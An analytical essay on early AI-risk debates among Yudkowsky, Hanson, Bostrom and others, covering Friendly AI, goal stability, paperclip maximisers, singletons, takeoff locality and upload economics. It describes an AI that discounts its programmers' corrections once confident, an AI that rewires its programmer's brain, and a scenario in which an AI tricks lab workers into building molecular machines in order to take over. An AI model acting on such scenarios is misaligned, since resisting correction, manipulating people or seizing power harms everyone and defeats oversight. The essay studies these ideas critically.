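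The result depends on the 9 in the top row, which means the programmers wrongly condemn only one friendly action in ten thousand. If the AI came to believe that they wrongly condemned one in ten, the same objection would raise the chance of unfriendliness only to 50%. The programmers' objections therefore have less effect as the AI gains confidence in its own judgement relative to theirs. Yudkowsky wanted that in the long run. He expected a mature Friendly AI to give its programmers no more authority than anyone else, and his model for it was Martin Luther King, not an obedient robot. But an AI that wrongly believed it had matured would stop listening to its programmers when it most needed correction.

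The AI would also have learned from the programmers that programmers are reliable. Yudkowsky thought this circularity was unavoidable but not fatal, because the AI could test many of their statements. He saw deliberate lies as a greater danger, because an AI that caught its programmers in one might doubt everything they had told it, including that they were reliable. His 1998 rule against lying to an AI therefore became a design requirement.

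An AI that accepts correction can still do great harm if the correction comes too late. In a series of imaginary conversations, a programmer tells an AI to love its mother and father, and it decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. A revised version aims to maximise his satisfaction with its goals, and proposes to rewire his brain so that he is satisfied. A third version accepts that it has misunderstood, but only after it has transformed the American Midwest. The last version asks before it acts, because a ten-second delay matters far less than destroying a region by mistake.

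Yudkowsky wanted the AI to eventually examine what had shaped its programmers' moral views, keeping the influence of good reasoning and discarding that of prejudice. He hoped that different teams who did this properly would end up with much the same Friendly AI. As in 1998, he expected a superintelligence to improve on its makers' morality, but he no longer relied on intelligence alone to make it care about doing so. The hope of agreement is the least secure part of the scheme, because people who reason carefully may still differ over basic values.

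### Why the first goals might be the last

Yudkowsky did not want to stop an AI from changing its goals. He thought that if it ever wanted to become unfriendly, its programmers had already failed. His example was Gandhi, who could have become evil but didn't want to, because people would have been hurt. Yudkowsky later imagined a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill. Gandhi would refuse it because he can foresee the killings and does not want them now.

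The argument applies equally to bad goals, so a machine devoted to park benches would refuse a pill that made it care about people. It also assumes that the machine can predict what a change will do to it. Gandhi might swallow a mislabelled pill, and an early AI might damage its goals while trying to make its code faster. The argument also needs qualifying for an AI with external reference semantics, which will accept some changes to its description of the good but must remain willing to keep looking for a better one.

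The goals of a single machine could then decide the whole future, if four things are true:

1. One system improves itself far beyond human ability before any rival can.
2. It gains enough physical power that nobody can stop it or correct it afterwards.
3. It keeps the aims it had when it first became able to redesign itself.
4. Intelligence does not lead to good aims unless they are there at the start.

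The Gandhi argument supports the third premise, and Bostrom's park bench example illustrates the fourth. The first two premises concern takeoff, and Yudkowsky treated them as his default scenario. He expected a single seed AI to reach superintelligence and nanotechnology very quickly, which would give it nearly absolute physical power, whether or not it chose to use that power.

He also had a reason to plan for this scenario even if it was unlikely. Just as an engineer designs a bridge for heavier traffic than anyone expects, he wanted goals that would hold up through a takeoff of hours or weeks, with no second chance. A traffic-control AI might endanger a few million people and a superintelligence billions, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a superintelligence deserved comparable attention. This is a good reason to prepare for a hard takeoff, but it isn't evidence that one will happen.

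If the first premise is false, trade and the threat of retaliation could restrain a machine that had no concern for people. Yudkowsky accepted that any intelligent agent has reason to cooperate with others of similar power, even if its only ambition is to build a 200-foot cheesecake. He thought this restraint would last only while AIs remained roughly our equals, and that a more powerful AI might "pension us off" with 1% of the galaxy. He also warned that one unfriendly AI among millions could do severe damage. But others could resist it, so its makers' mistake would not alone decide the outcome.

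### Paperclips

Bostrom returned to the subject in a 2003 paper, "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Its best-known example is a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. This improves on the park benches because it includes an answer to his question about why anyone would build such a machine. Well-meaning programmers might build one by accident if they made a mistake in specifying its goal.

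The paperclip example combines two claims. The first is that a very intelligent machine can have a worthless goal. The second is that such a goal gives it a reason to harm people, even if it has nothing against them, because it can use the atoms in their bodies. Years later Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of these claims he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are "not automatically nice", although he found much of the terminology too jargon-laden to judge. A sceptic can accept both claims and still doubt that any paperclip maker would become powerful enough to carry out its plan.

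Rakesh Kapoor, a critic of another of Bostrom's papers, objected that AI is "value-less and soul-less" and has no link to human moral values. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, Bostrom agreed that building such machines would involve considerable risks, but said that the machines might reduce other dangers and that it was far from obvious that slowing the work would make it safer. Another critic of the paper, Steve Fuller, argued that technology changes history only when it reaches a critical mass of ordinary people. Bostrom replied that a few early AIs could have large effects through their inventions, such as machines that copied themselves and made other products cheaply.

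### What people would want if they knew more

*Creating Friendly AI* mostly concerned how a machine could acquire good goals and keep them. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what those goals should be. He distinguished what people decide from what they want in a deeper sense. If someone chooses box A because she believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in the deeper sense she wants box B.

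LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains that an AI would predict what humanity as a whole would wish for if people were better informed, thought faster and were closer to the kind of people they hope to be. It would take its goals from the wishes on which people agreed. The programmers would specify only this procedure, so their own moral opinions would count for no more than anyone else's.

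Yudkowsky intended this only as a starting procedure. In a 2004 mailing-list post, he explained that extrapolating humanity's wishes might lead to changing the procedure, or to writing a program that was not a Friendly AI at all. This guards against a mistake in the procedure only if the procedure is already good enough to reveal it. The result might also depend on choices that look technical, such as how much and in what order to educate the imaginary people, and how much agreement to require.

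LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two of the proposal's main problems: there might be no agreement to find, and the program would be extremely difficult to write. It adds that Yudkowsky considered his essay obsolete almost as soon as he published it, because it confused a procedure for starting a Friendly AI with a description of a pleasant world to live in. In the essay, Yudkowsky joked that it should stay current until he had an unexpected insight in late June, and an update reported that the insight took two days.

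In December 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that he had once been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences, which was the central claim of his 1998 comment, and that he would probably have made the mistake even if nobody on the Extropians list had pressed him about it. He later dismissed everything he had produced in 2002 or earlier, including the 2001 design. He kept the problem of how a mind could precisely modify all of itself, including the part that does the modifying. His website described a formal theory of this as research still to be done, and he had not solved the problem when he argued for its importance in his 2008 debate with Hanson.

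### Markets, law and the Sysop

The most controversial part of the early work was the "Sysop Scenario", in which a Friendly superintelligence would act as an operating system for all the matter in human space. Nobody could kill, hurt or alter anyone without permission, because the Sysop would not carry out the action. People would otherwise be free to do as they liked. Yudkowsky called the scenario a side issue, a possible result of Friendliness rather than part of its definition. It was an awkward proposal to bring to the Extropians, whose principles, according to *The Extropian Creed*, included the rule of law, decentralised power and "exchange over compulsion".

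In September 2000 Alex Bokov suggested on the Extropians list that a worldwide system of markets and reputations, which he called an EarthWeb, could direct powerful technology instead. He argued that it would be easier to build than a superintelligence, and friendly to human goals by definition, since humans would run it. Yudkowsky answered that it would be only as friendly as it was smart, and predicted six billion people "shouting their prejudices at top volume". He had read Hanson's paper on prediction markets, but it had not changed his mind. He also argued that anyone who built a superintelligence could break an EarthWeb.

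The last point is serious, but it again assumes that a single project could overpower everyone else. His complaint about human judgement also applies to his own plan, because fallible people would have to design the Sysop. He could reply that they would only have to be right about an architecture that corrects their other errors. That is a smaller task, but if they failed, no market or court would remain to correct the mistake.

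Anders Sandberg objected in August 2001 that the Sysop was an enlightened despot in a science-fiction setting. He argued that such rulers fail because they can't know what everyone wants. To watch over a society, an AI would have to process about as much information as the society itself, and it would have to grow as other minds became more complex. It would either limit their growth or use most of society's resources for monitoring. Sandberg preferred a system in which disasters sometimes happen and countermeasures evolve, though he admitted that this was messy and hard to analyse.

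Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute compared the Sysop to the American constitution, which rules some things out but does not limit what people build on top of it. He argued that the Sysop would need to be only as intelligent as the most complex individual it protected, since it could study each new thing once, remember the result and send copies of itself wherever they were needed. This answers part of Sandberg's objection, but harmless things can be dangerous in combination, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of things. Eugen Leitl made a similar point about the computing power required the following year, and Yudkowsky asked to see the numbers.

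Other Extropians cared more about liberty than about information. One asked whether the Sysop would override people "for my own good" and what it would do when some of them rebelled. Yudkowsky generally answered that the Sysop should respect individual choice, but he saw that this could be harsh. He quoted Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which a citizen may go mad and suffer for ages because nobody can help without consent, and asked why the citizen could not have authorised help in advance. In 2002 another critic called absolute enforcement intrinsically evil, no matter who did it. Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were evil too. The comparison is weak because somebody would choose the Sysop's laws, unlike those of physics.

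Some of Yudkowsky's opponents argued that competing, self-interested AIs would outperform a community that shared one goal, as capitalist societies outperform communist ones. Yudkowsky replied in *Creating Friendly AI* that human economies rely on self-interest because humans are selfish. He argued that AIs with a common goal could still trade, or direct resources to the best thinkers, whenever that served the goal, and could also use arrangements that selfish agents can't sustain. This is a good reply to the claim that efficiency requires selfishness, but it leaves the problem of finding out what billions of people want, which prices help to solve.

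The computer scientist Bill Hibbard thought Yudkowsky's fundamental error was neglecting politics. Yudkowsky had written that regulators would probably favour unworkable theories of Friendly AI, and that nobody had the power to make the world give up AI research. Hibbard argued in 2003 that safe AI would need a political process. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) welcomed the newer proposal because it no longer relied on undefined words such as "good" and "valid", but complained that it still discounted politics before the singularity. He had earlier suggested building machines that valued expressions of human happiness. Such a machine might produce the expressions without the happiness, as the AI in the imaginary conversations offered to rewire its programmer's brain. Yudkowsky criticised Hibbard's suggestion in a draft chapter, and told him in 2006 that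 many other AI researchers had made similar mistakes.

Regulation could require tests, slow a reckless project or give others time to respond, but it could not make a badly chosen goal safe. How much it could achieve depends on how long the dangerous stage lasts and how many people can see it happening. A government might manage a transition that takes decades and involves a whole industry, but it would have little chance of correcting a secret project that went from harmless to unstoppable in a week.

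## Whether one project could outrun the world

For a secret project to go from harmless to unstoppable in a week, it must grow very fast and also outgrow everyone else. Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed the second requirement under the name "locality", which concerns the project's share of the world's productive capability. Suppose that share starts at a millionth, and both the project and the rest of the world then double their capability a hundred times in a year. The project still has about a millionth of the total. To match everyone else combined, it needs about twenty more doublings than they get in the same period, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

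Growth can also be local without being especially fast. A project that doubled every year while the rest of the world doubled every fifteen years would equal the rest of the world in size after a little over 21 years.

In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) used "local singularity" to mean a sudden advance that lets one small group make further advances and take over everything before anyone can stop it. This description combines outgrowing the world with ruling it, but a group could outgrow its neighbours and leave them in peace, or use a decisive weapon to conquer richer ones.

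### The first assembler and the singleton

Eric Drexler described such a takeover in *Engines of Creation* (1986). An "assembler" would be a molecular machine that could build things, including copies of itself, by putting atoms in place. Drexler imagined one that took a thousand seconds to make a copy. The number of assemblers would then double 36 times in ten hours, from one to more than 68 billion. With enough raw material, together they would weigh a ton in less than a day. Drexler argued that the first state to build assemblers could quickly create a decisive military force, since the machines could also make weapons. He hoped that cooperating democracies would hold the lead and use it to build defences.

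The doubling shows how quickly a leader could turn one working assembler into an arsenal, but not how long the leader would be the only one with an assembler or whether it could use that time to stop the others.

The Extropians argued about this in September 1999, after Hanson posted his essay to their list. Hanson explained why a technological takeover seemed to worry people more than a military coup. People have long feared coups, so they watch for them, but supposedly few would notice a sudden technical advance or be able to stop it. He found a takeover by a small laboratory hard to take seriously. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought a sudden takeover would need at least a small country or a very large laboratory, and more likely a large country, unless AI could already do much of the design work when somebody built the first assembler. If a small laboratory did develop the technology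 first, he feared that more than one great power would get hold of it.

Yudkowsky also thought that even crude nanotechnology would be enough to conquer most countries, if it could slip through their defences and cause small explosions in exactly the right places. Hanson told him that this vastly underestimated the problem, and compared it to the cartoon mice Pinky and the Brain trying to take over the world and failing in every episode. Small explosions might well kill a government's leaders, but the attacker would then have to run the country.

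Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gave the name "singleton" to the kind of world order that a successful takeover would produce, one with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its territory, including taxation. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth.

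The definition doesn't cover how the singleton came to power or how it governs. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that enforces a few basic rules and is otherwise hardly noticeable. Even a moral code might be enough, if its followers favoured one another so consistently that everyone else found it worthwhile to join. A singleton could therefore form slowly, by agreement, without any local intelligence explosion.

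Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the long trend from hunting bands to chiefdoms, nation states and international bodies. He also thought that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology could use it to stop others from catching up. A singleton could prevent arms races and a wasteful scramble to colonise space. Bostrom noted that Hanson's model predicted such a scramble if there were no singleton. But if a singleton turned bad, good surveillance might make it permanent, and no healthier society would be left to overtake it, take in its refugees or show its people an alternative.

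The historical trend toward larger social organizations supports the idea of a singleton much better than that of a local explosion, since most of these organizations grew by absorbing or uniting many groups over centuries. Bostrom cited Drexler for the idea that one project could gain a decisive lead, but did not estimate how large that lead would be.

### A threshold that one project crosses first

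In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", Yudkowsky (2006) tried to explain how an AI project might get such a lead. He circulated a draft that year, thanking Hanson among others for comments. The chapter appeared in July 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, so it was the most recent long statement of his position when the debate began.

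Yudkowsky argued that people underestimate intelligence because they think of the differences between one person and another. They picture a brilliant professor with little money and conclude that intelligence is no match for money or guns, overlooking that human intelligence produced both. Humans had no claws, armour or other obvious advantages over lions and wolves, and they won by inventing new ways to fight. He wrote that everyone from the village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot on a scale that runs from an amoeba to a human.

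An AI that climbed this scale steadily might therefore seem stupid for years, as it passed the level of a mouse and then a chimpanzee, and then cross the whole human range in about a month. Rivals and governments would have little warning. But the scale has no units, so a short distance on it could take a long time to cross. Chess programs played like ordinary amateurs in the late 1960s but did not beat the world champion in a match until 1997. Yudkowsky did not rely on a steady climb, since he thought sharp jumps were more likely.

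Yudkowsky illustrated the jump with Fermi's atomic pile. Suppose each improvement that an AI makes to itself leads on average to *k* further improvements. If *k* is 0.9994, one initial improvement produces a chain of about 1,667, because the sum 1 + *k* + *k*² and so on comes to 1/(1 − *k*). If *k* is 1.0006, the chain keeps growing until something outside the formula stops it. The physicists in Chicago added uranium and graphite at the same steady pace before and after the pile's chain reaction became self-sustaining. Yudkowsky concluded that the speed of AI research is no guide to the speed of an AI once it exists.

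This matters for locality because two projects could be almost equally good and still fall on opposite sides of the line. The leader would only need to cross first, and could do so without better scientists or much more money than its rivals. Yudkowsky's precedent was the human species. Chimpanzees are our close relatives, but humans have all the technology because our ancestors reached speech, tools and abstract thought a little sooner. If AI works the same way, only one project has to build a Friendly AI, but it has to succeed on its first attempt, before anyone less careful crosses the line.

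Reactors did not give their inventors a lasting monopoly. The Soviet Union had a working reactor by the end of 1946, four years after Fermi's. Yudkowsky could answer that a reactor does not design a better reactor. His comparison with chimpanzees has a different weakness. Rival laboratories can read each other's blueprints, hire each other's engineers and steal each other's tools, which chimpanzees could not do to our ancestors. In 1998 Hanson had explained how humanity outpaced the other animals by the rapid spread of new tools, farming and forms of social organisation from one human group to another.

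Yudkowsky acknowledged that he could not calculate any of this from a well-tested theory. As in 2001, he wanted plans that would survive a sharp jump and do no harm if none came.

### How fast rivals catch up

In a 1998 comment on Vinge, Anders Sandberg asked whether technology makes groups more alike or drives them apart. A group that gets a useful technology early becomes richer and is more likely to get the next one early too. Exponential growth then produces exponentially growing differences. Trade, published research and imitation work against this, as does the sale of knowledge, because the seller still has the knowledge afterward. The outcome depends on whether new inventions appear faster than existing ones spread.

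If rivals always trail the leader by a time *L*, and the leader's capability doubles every *d*, then the leader is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as they are.

| Leader's doubling time | Lead over rivals one month behind | Lead over rivals one year behind |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.004 times | 1.05 times |
| 1 year | 1.06 times | 2 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 4,096 times |
| 1 week | about 20 times | about 4.5 quadrillion times |

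When capability grows at the speed of the ordinary economy, a one-year lead gives a project almost no advantage. If capability doubles every week, a one-year lead would be overwhelming, though rivals might still be able to resist a project that is one month ahead. A fast takeoff therefore makes it more likely that one project could outrun the world, unless copying speeds up as well.

Sandberg thought that the spread of new technology would keep pace with growth. New technologies had been spreading through society faster than old ones. Swedes still called the mobile phone a "yuppie's teddy bear", although by 1998 a sizeable part of the population owned one. A more advanced group also has a reason to trade with a less advanced one, since each can specialise in what it does comparatively best. But people with valuable information may trade it mainly with one another, which he saw as a force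 against its spread. He expected methods of increasing intelligence to speed up both growth and the spread of technology, but did not know which would speed up more.

Sandberg also argued that small groups can't stay far ahead in everything. As knowledge grows, people have to specialise, and a complicated project needs specialists from many fields. A small group must then grow by hiring them. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was between the population of a small nation and the whole world economy.

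That estimate is for human specialists. If a project had one program that could learn any field, it could make a thousand copies and train each in a different speciality. Yudkowsky had much the same reason for making his exception for AI that can do design work. The copies would still lack the practical knowledge that specialists pick up in factories and laboratories and seldom write down.

Some people at the time spoke of "dominant technologies", which would give their first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. Sandberg set four conditions for one:

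- No other technology can stop it, including simple methods such as hiding and infiltration.
- Its owner is far enough ahead to prevent anyone from developing a similar or competing technology.
- The owner can detect such attempts.
- The owner is clearly willing to use it to gain dominance, even if desperate opponents might strike back irrationally.

Nuclear weapons failed this test. The United States was the only country that had them from 1945 to 1949, but it could not control their development worldwide. Soviet spies worked inside the American project, and the Soviet Union detonated its first bomb years earlier than American intelligence had thought most likely. The United States was also unwilling to start a war to protect its monopoly. Sandberg expected superintelligence and nanotechnology to arrive under similar conditions, after much earlier research, with several competing groups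 and many prototypes.

His conditions are useful because they break "taking over the world" into separate tasks. A superintelligent machine might find detection easier than the American government did, and it might be more willing to act. The bomb is also an imperfect comparison, because having one did not help physicists invent new weapons faster and faster. Still, a believer in a local explosion has to expect all four conditions to hold while the lead lasts.

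### Why specialists seldom leave the economy

Hanson's essay takes its title from "autarky", economists' word for self-sufficiency. He argued that people who expect dramatic technological change also tend to expect some part of the future world to depend very little on the rest. Besides the local singularity, his examples included space colonies, private legal systems and "genie" factories that make almost anything from a few simple chemicals.

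The idea of a genie factory, which could turn any design into a finished product, illustrates the mistake Hanson had in mind. In the revised 2001 essay, he put manufacturing at about 15% of American-style economic output and the physical equipment for it at about 5%. Control over single atoms promises to directly make only that equipment cheap. A genie factory would also need to plan production, check quality, deal with waste and recover from errors without human help. Most of the promised saving therefore comes from very advanced AI, which enthusiasts had assumed without noticing.

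Hanson had made a similar point on the list in 1996, when Dan Clemmensen suggested that nanotechnology would make local production cheaper than transport, so that anyone could drop out of the global economy. Hanson replied that a modern economy needs more than efficient physical production, because somebody also has to invent products, market them and retool factories to make them.

Applied to a local singularity, the argument runs as follows:

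1. Progress in one field depends on progress in many others. Each generation of smaller chips is harder to design, for example, but a richer world can afford to spend more on the problem.
2. When regions were isolated from one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly.
3. A group that relies only on its own advances gives up the benefit of everyone else's.
4. It can outgrow the world only if some field of technology needs nothing but its own advances to keep improving, and if progress in that one field is enough to take over.
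5. The world has not yet seen such a technology.

Chris Hibbert, another member of the list, wrote in July 2000 that the essay gave too little weight to how much groups depend on one another for inventions as well as for goods. He thought this dependence made it doubtful that anyone would get a breakthrough far ahead of the rest.

Hanson suggested that people make the mistake because their ancestors lived in small, largely self-sufficient tribes, and they picture the future the same way. If true, this explains only why someone might believe in a local singularity without good evidence. He granted that a high degree of self-sufficiency was physically possible, but questioned whether people would find it worthwhile. That seems the right question for space colonies. A group that wants power might accept the drawbacks, though if self-sufficiency slows its growth, it would find it harder to outgrow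 everyone else.

Another of Hanson's predictions has aged badly. He expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build one program that could pass for a human in conversation. He thought broad common sense would stay expensive to put into software, and that machines would do narrow jobs while people supplied general knowledge. Large language models instead put a wide range of knowledge into one program that is cheap to copy. This weakens his case against general AI more than his case against self-sufficiency, because developers train these models on the writing of millions of people and run them on chips from a worldwide industry.

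### What a project could make and what it would buy

A hypothetical company shows how far the two arguments conflict. It has a hundred employees and a rented data centre, and its program has become better than they are at improving the program's own code.

| What the project needs | Could it make this itself? | Could it buy this? |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | Yes, as long as new ideas don't require much more computing | In part, by hiring people and using published methods |
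| More computing power | Not soon, because it would need a chip factory and that factory's suppliers | Yes, while it has money and sellers are willing |
| Electricity, buildings and repairs | Only with capable robots | Yes |
| Laboratory experiments | Not at first | Often, from commercial laboratories |
| Protection from governments and rivals | Eventually it would have to | Only in part |

Only the first row resembles the isolated technology in Hanson's fourth step, and his argument is strongest in the second row. The most advanced machine for printing circuits on chips has more than 100,000 parts, and a program that could design a better machine would still have to get its parts made. This dependence already affects AI developers. Since 2022, American export controls have made it harder for Chinese laboratories to get the most advanced AI chips, however good their programmers are.

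But a project doesn't have to be self-sufficient to outgrow the world. It can buy what it can't make, provided its suppliers don't learn how to copy it. In an example from Yudkowsky's chapter, an AI works out how to design proteins that fold into useful shapes, then emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesize them to order, some of which promised delivery in 72 hours. It pays or tricks someone into mixing the contents of the vials. The proteins form a crude molecular machine, which builds a better one, and so on until the AI has full nanotechnology. Yudkowsky imagined that this might take about a week after the AI solved the folding problem.

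The story answers the claim that an AI would be stuck inside its computer, because the AI relies on the world's division of labour until it no longer needs it. But most of the difficulty is in the steps the story covers with "and so on". Each new machine would have to work, and an AI with no experience of building them would probably need many failed experiments, waiting for deliveries between them. Twenty rounds at 72 hours each would take two months. AI systems learned to predict the shapes of most natural proteins in the early 2020s, and no molecular factories followed, though Yudkowsky's AI would also have to design proteins that worked together as a machine.

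A project can buy only so much, even when everything works. If it wants a noticeable share of the world's chips, it will push up their price and attract attention. To pay for them it must sell something valuable, and rivals will then learn what is possible even if they don't learn how it works. Until the project can defend itself, a government can cut off its electricity. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made a similar point in 1998, writing that whoever passed through a singularity would still have to protect their physical needs from an outraged majority. Vinge thought it plausible that superhumans would soon have their own infrastructure and not depend much on those left behind, but he didn't estimate how soon.

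In this example, Hanson seems right that a lone project would depend on others for longer than the phrase "self-improving AI" suggests, and Yudkowsky seems right that its share could still grow if the important improvements were in software that nobody else could copy. The dangerous period would begin when the project no longer needed suppliers who could refuse it.

### Racing for a lead

People might act on the belief that one project could gain a decisive lead, even if that belief is false. In his reply to Sandberg, Vinge called a hard takeoff during an arms race one of the few really deadly possibilities. He imagined two nations with military superintelligence programmes, each convinced that the first to succeed would win for good. Each would spy on the other with better and better technology, and the race would shrink to a few final hours in which both took enormous risks. Vinge thought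 this might cause human extinction. In his scenario, spying keeps the two sides nearly level, which makes each more desperate. Sandberg and Hanson mostly counted diffusion as a protection against domination, but it does not protect against this danger.

In late 2026, no developer has visibly pulled far ahead of the others. Several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have led public rankings at different times. The best models that anyone can download are some months behind the leaders. Developers already use AI to write code and help with their research, so this kind of feedback can evidently operate for a while without one company pulling far ahead. But the leading companies have stronger unreleased models, so public rankings may understate a lead. A lead of some months would also matter far more if doubling times fell to weeks.

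Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to most of these arguments in their posts of November and December 2008. Yudkowsky discussed Drexler's scenario again in "Total Nano Domination", and Hanson reposted selections from "Dreams of Autarky". In "Total Tech Wars", Hanson objected to treating new technology as a winner-take-all fight, because people who believe it is one will act as if it is. Yudkowsky answered with "Singletons Rule OK". He returned to the threshold in "Hard Takeoff", and in "Permitted Possibilities, & Locality" he doubted that AIs with different designs could easily exchange what they had learned. Hanson replied in "Shared AI Wins" that developers would settle on common standards, as they had with earlier technologies, and that projects that could share parts and knowledge would beat those that worked alone.

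## Hanson on uploads, investment and machine labour

Hanson had doubts about a lone project, but he did not expect slow change. In three papers, one from 1994 and two from 1998, he asked what could make the whole world economy grow explosively. He concluded that most new technologies could not, but that cheap artificial workers could, whether copied from brains or programmed.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

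In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) started from a guess, based on his experience as an AI researcher, that designing intelligence from scratch is one of the hardest tasks engineers will ever face. If he was right, computers would match the brain's processing power well before anyone knew how to program them to think. Uploading would avoid this problem. It needs fast computers, a model of each kind of small brain unit, such as a synapse or a cell, and a way to take a real brain apart and record every unit, its state and its connections.

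Uploading does not require a theory of how the brain's units together produce thought. Hanson compared it to porting software, since a programmer who understands the language of an old program can move it to a new machine without knowing how the program works. If every modelled unit responds to its neighbours much as the real one did, the whole model should respond to the world much as the original person did. He thought such a model must exist, because influences inside the brain are local and brains keep working despite small disturbances. He left open whether an upload would feel anything, but he expected it to act as if it did and many people to believe it.

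The weak point is how good the model has to be. Hanson expected early attempts to miss important details, such as how hormones regulate emotion, and thought most almost-uploads would go mad or attempt suicide. An upload can't be checked against a specification, as a ported program can, because no specification exists for a person.

When a member of the Extropians list suggested in 2000 that robots with animal-level intelligence would be easier to build and could do almost all physical work, Hanson answered that real animals are already cheap and come with bodies, yet very few organisations manage to replace much human labour with them. This is why he cared about human-level minds in particular. His guess that uploads would come first has held up less well. Nobody has uploaded a human brain, and trained neural networks already do a good deal of skilled work. But most of the paper's economics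 requires only a capable worker that is cheap to copy, and a trained network is one too.

### What copying does to wages

People take about twenty years to raise and train. A copy of an upload has all the original's skills at once, so the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could build brains and bodies for them. Hanson considered an upload who is a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. She would agree to be copied if the copy could earn enough for a life she considers worth living. The copy would need no savings, because it could borrow the price of its hardware.

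Suppose a brain and body cost $200,000, lenders charge 10% a year, and an uploaded contract lawyer would accept a life on $10,000 a year. Each copy of her must then earn $30,000 a year to cover interest and living expenses. As long as contract lawyers earn more than that, she can keep making copies, and the extra lawyers push the wage down until it reaches $30,000. If the brain and body cost $20,000 instead, the wage falls to $12,000.

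The result would be the same even if most uploads refused to copy themselves. A few willing ones would be enough, provided they were too numerous to agree to keep wages up. A large fraction of contract lawyers would then be copies of one person, and many of the previous lawyers would be out of work even though the profession had grown.

Hanson expected several things to slow uploads' replacement of human workers. The first uploads would have poor bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. Copies of one person would think alike, which would handicap them in creative work. People learn most jobs from colleagues, so an upload that thought much faster than its colleagues would gain little at first. He did not expect any of this to protect a profession for long, because if no upload knew a well-paid trade, copies would borrow money to learn it.

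Using Drexler's published designs for molecular computers, Hanson calculated that an upload could have a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall, with a brain that ran about 260 times faster than a person's and used about 16 watts. Billions of such uploads could live in one high-rise, if it had enough power and cooling.

### Selection among copies, and who gets richer

Wages would fall until either no capable upload thought another copy worth making at that wage, or copies became too poor to do the work. Hanson expected the first limit to keep falling, because selection would favour uploads who valued life even when it was hard. Natural selection has had only about a dozen human generations to act since incomes began their long rise, but uploads could produce many generations quickly and pass on their values almost perfectly. Lenders would speed up this selection by looking for capable people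 with unusually low demands, since they would be the most likely to repay.

Uploads would not necessarily become as poor as possible, because a family that copied itself recklessly would run out of money. A family that avoided copying, though, would shrink as a share of the population. Hanson expected the winners to give up any comfort that didn't raise their long-run productivity enough to justify the expense. He also expected them to lose much of their fear of death. A copy made for a risky venture, and shut down when it failed, might see this as similar to forgetting a party after drinking too much.

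Total wealth could still rise while wages fell. If a profession has ten times as many workers and each earns a quarter as much, its total pay is two and a half times as high. Part of that would go to whoever had lent the money for the copies. Hanson argued that people who owned a typical mixture of shares, property and loans would therefore gain more from the transition than they lost in wages, and could stop working. People with nothing to sell but their labour would lose. He advised readers to diversify, if possible by selling fractions of their future wages. Governments could tax uploads to compensate the losers, though he noted that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

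In July 2000 Hal Finney wrote that he was still worried about the uploads' quality of life. Hanson's paper had compared uploads to parents, who could have more money and leisure without children but prefer to have them. The comparison works for copies whose originals chose freely, but not for the stolen copies Hanson feared, which pirates might torture into working as slaves. It is also weaker once selection has acted, because a population bred to accept hard lives would approve of them however hard they became.

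Hanson opposed delaying the technology because hardware would keep improving during a ban. Uploads would then be cheaper to copy when they arrived, the change would be more sudden, and copies of the first few dozen might fill almost every kind of job. He also thought uploads were unlikely to seize power by force if they lived, worked and traded with everyone else. He compared them to short people, who don't rise up and kill tall people, partly because some of their best friends are tall and partly because they can't be sure who would be next. Yudkowsky's approach to safety depends on designing a machine's goals, whereas Hanson's uploads would start with human goals and live under human law. But Hanson had just argued that selection would change those goals quickly, and the friendships he relied on might not survive that change.

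His scenario already contains a sudden break and a great concentration of jobs in a few families of copies. No single project takes over, because the copies compete with one another and owe money to many lenders. Hanson mentioned that some families might be very loyal and might decide centrally how many copies to create in order to keep prices up. He treated this as a question of pricing, but a family of a billion loyal copies could also act together in other ways.

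### Investment and the two modes of growth

Four years later, Hanson (1998) asked in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* what any technology would have to do to make the economy grow as fast as enthusiasts expected. Computing power had been doubling about every two years, while consumption per person had been doubling about every 35. He analysed the difference in terms of the supply of and demand for capital, by which he meant anything that helps to make what people want, including skills and knowledge.

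Technology determines which investment projects are possible. Arranged from best to worst, they form a demand curve for capital. Savers supply the capital, and they want a higher return before they will put aside a larger share. The economy undertakes projects down to the one whose return is just good enough to attract a saver. Three equations describe this balance:

- r = p + a·g. Savers require a market return *r* equal to the rate *p* at which they discount the future, plus an allowance for growth in consumption per person, *g*. People who expect to be richer later value extra money less then, and *a* measures how strongly.
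- r = i·A. The worst project undertaken yields a total return *A*, but the investor receives only a fraction *i* of it. Other people get the rest, for instance by copying an invention.
- g + n = s·A. Total growth, including population growth *n*, equals the fraction *s* of capital used to make more capital, times the return.

Hanson took *p* to be 3% a year, which halves the weight of a benefit every 23 years. He thought evolution had set it near this level, because a child born a generation later carries half a parent's genes. For 1995 he used n = 1.4%, a = 1, i = 0.5 and s = 0.34. Combining the first two equations gives i·A = p + a·g, and the third gives g = s·A − n. Substituting one into the other gives:

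A = (p − a·n)/(i − a·s) = (3% − 1.4%)/(0.5 − 0.34) = 10%

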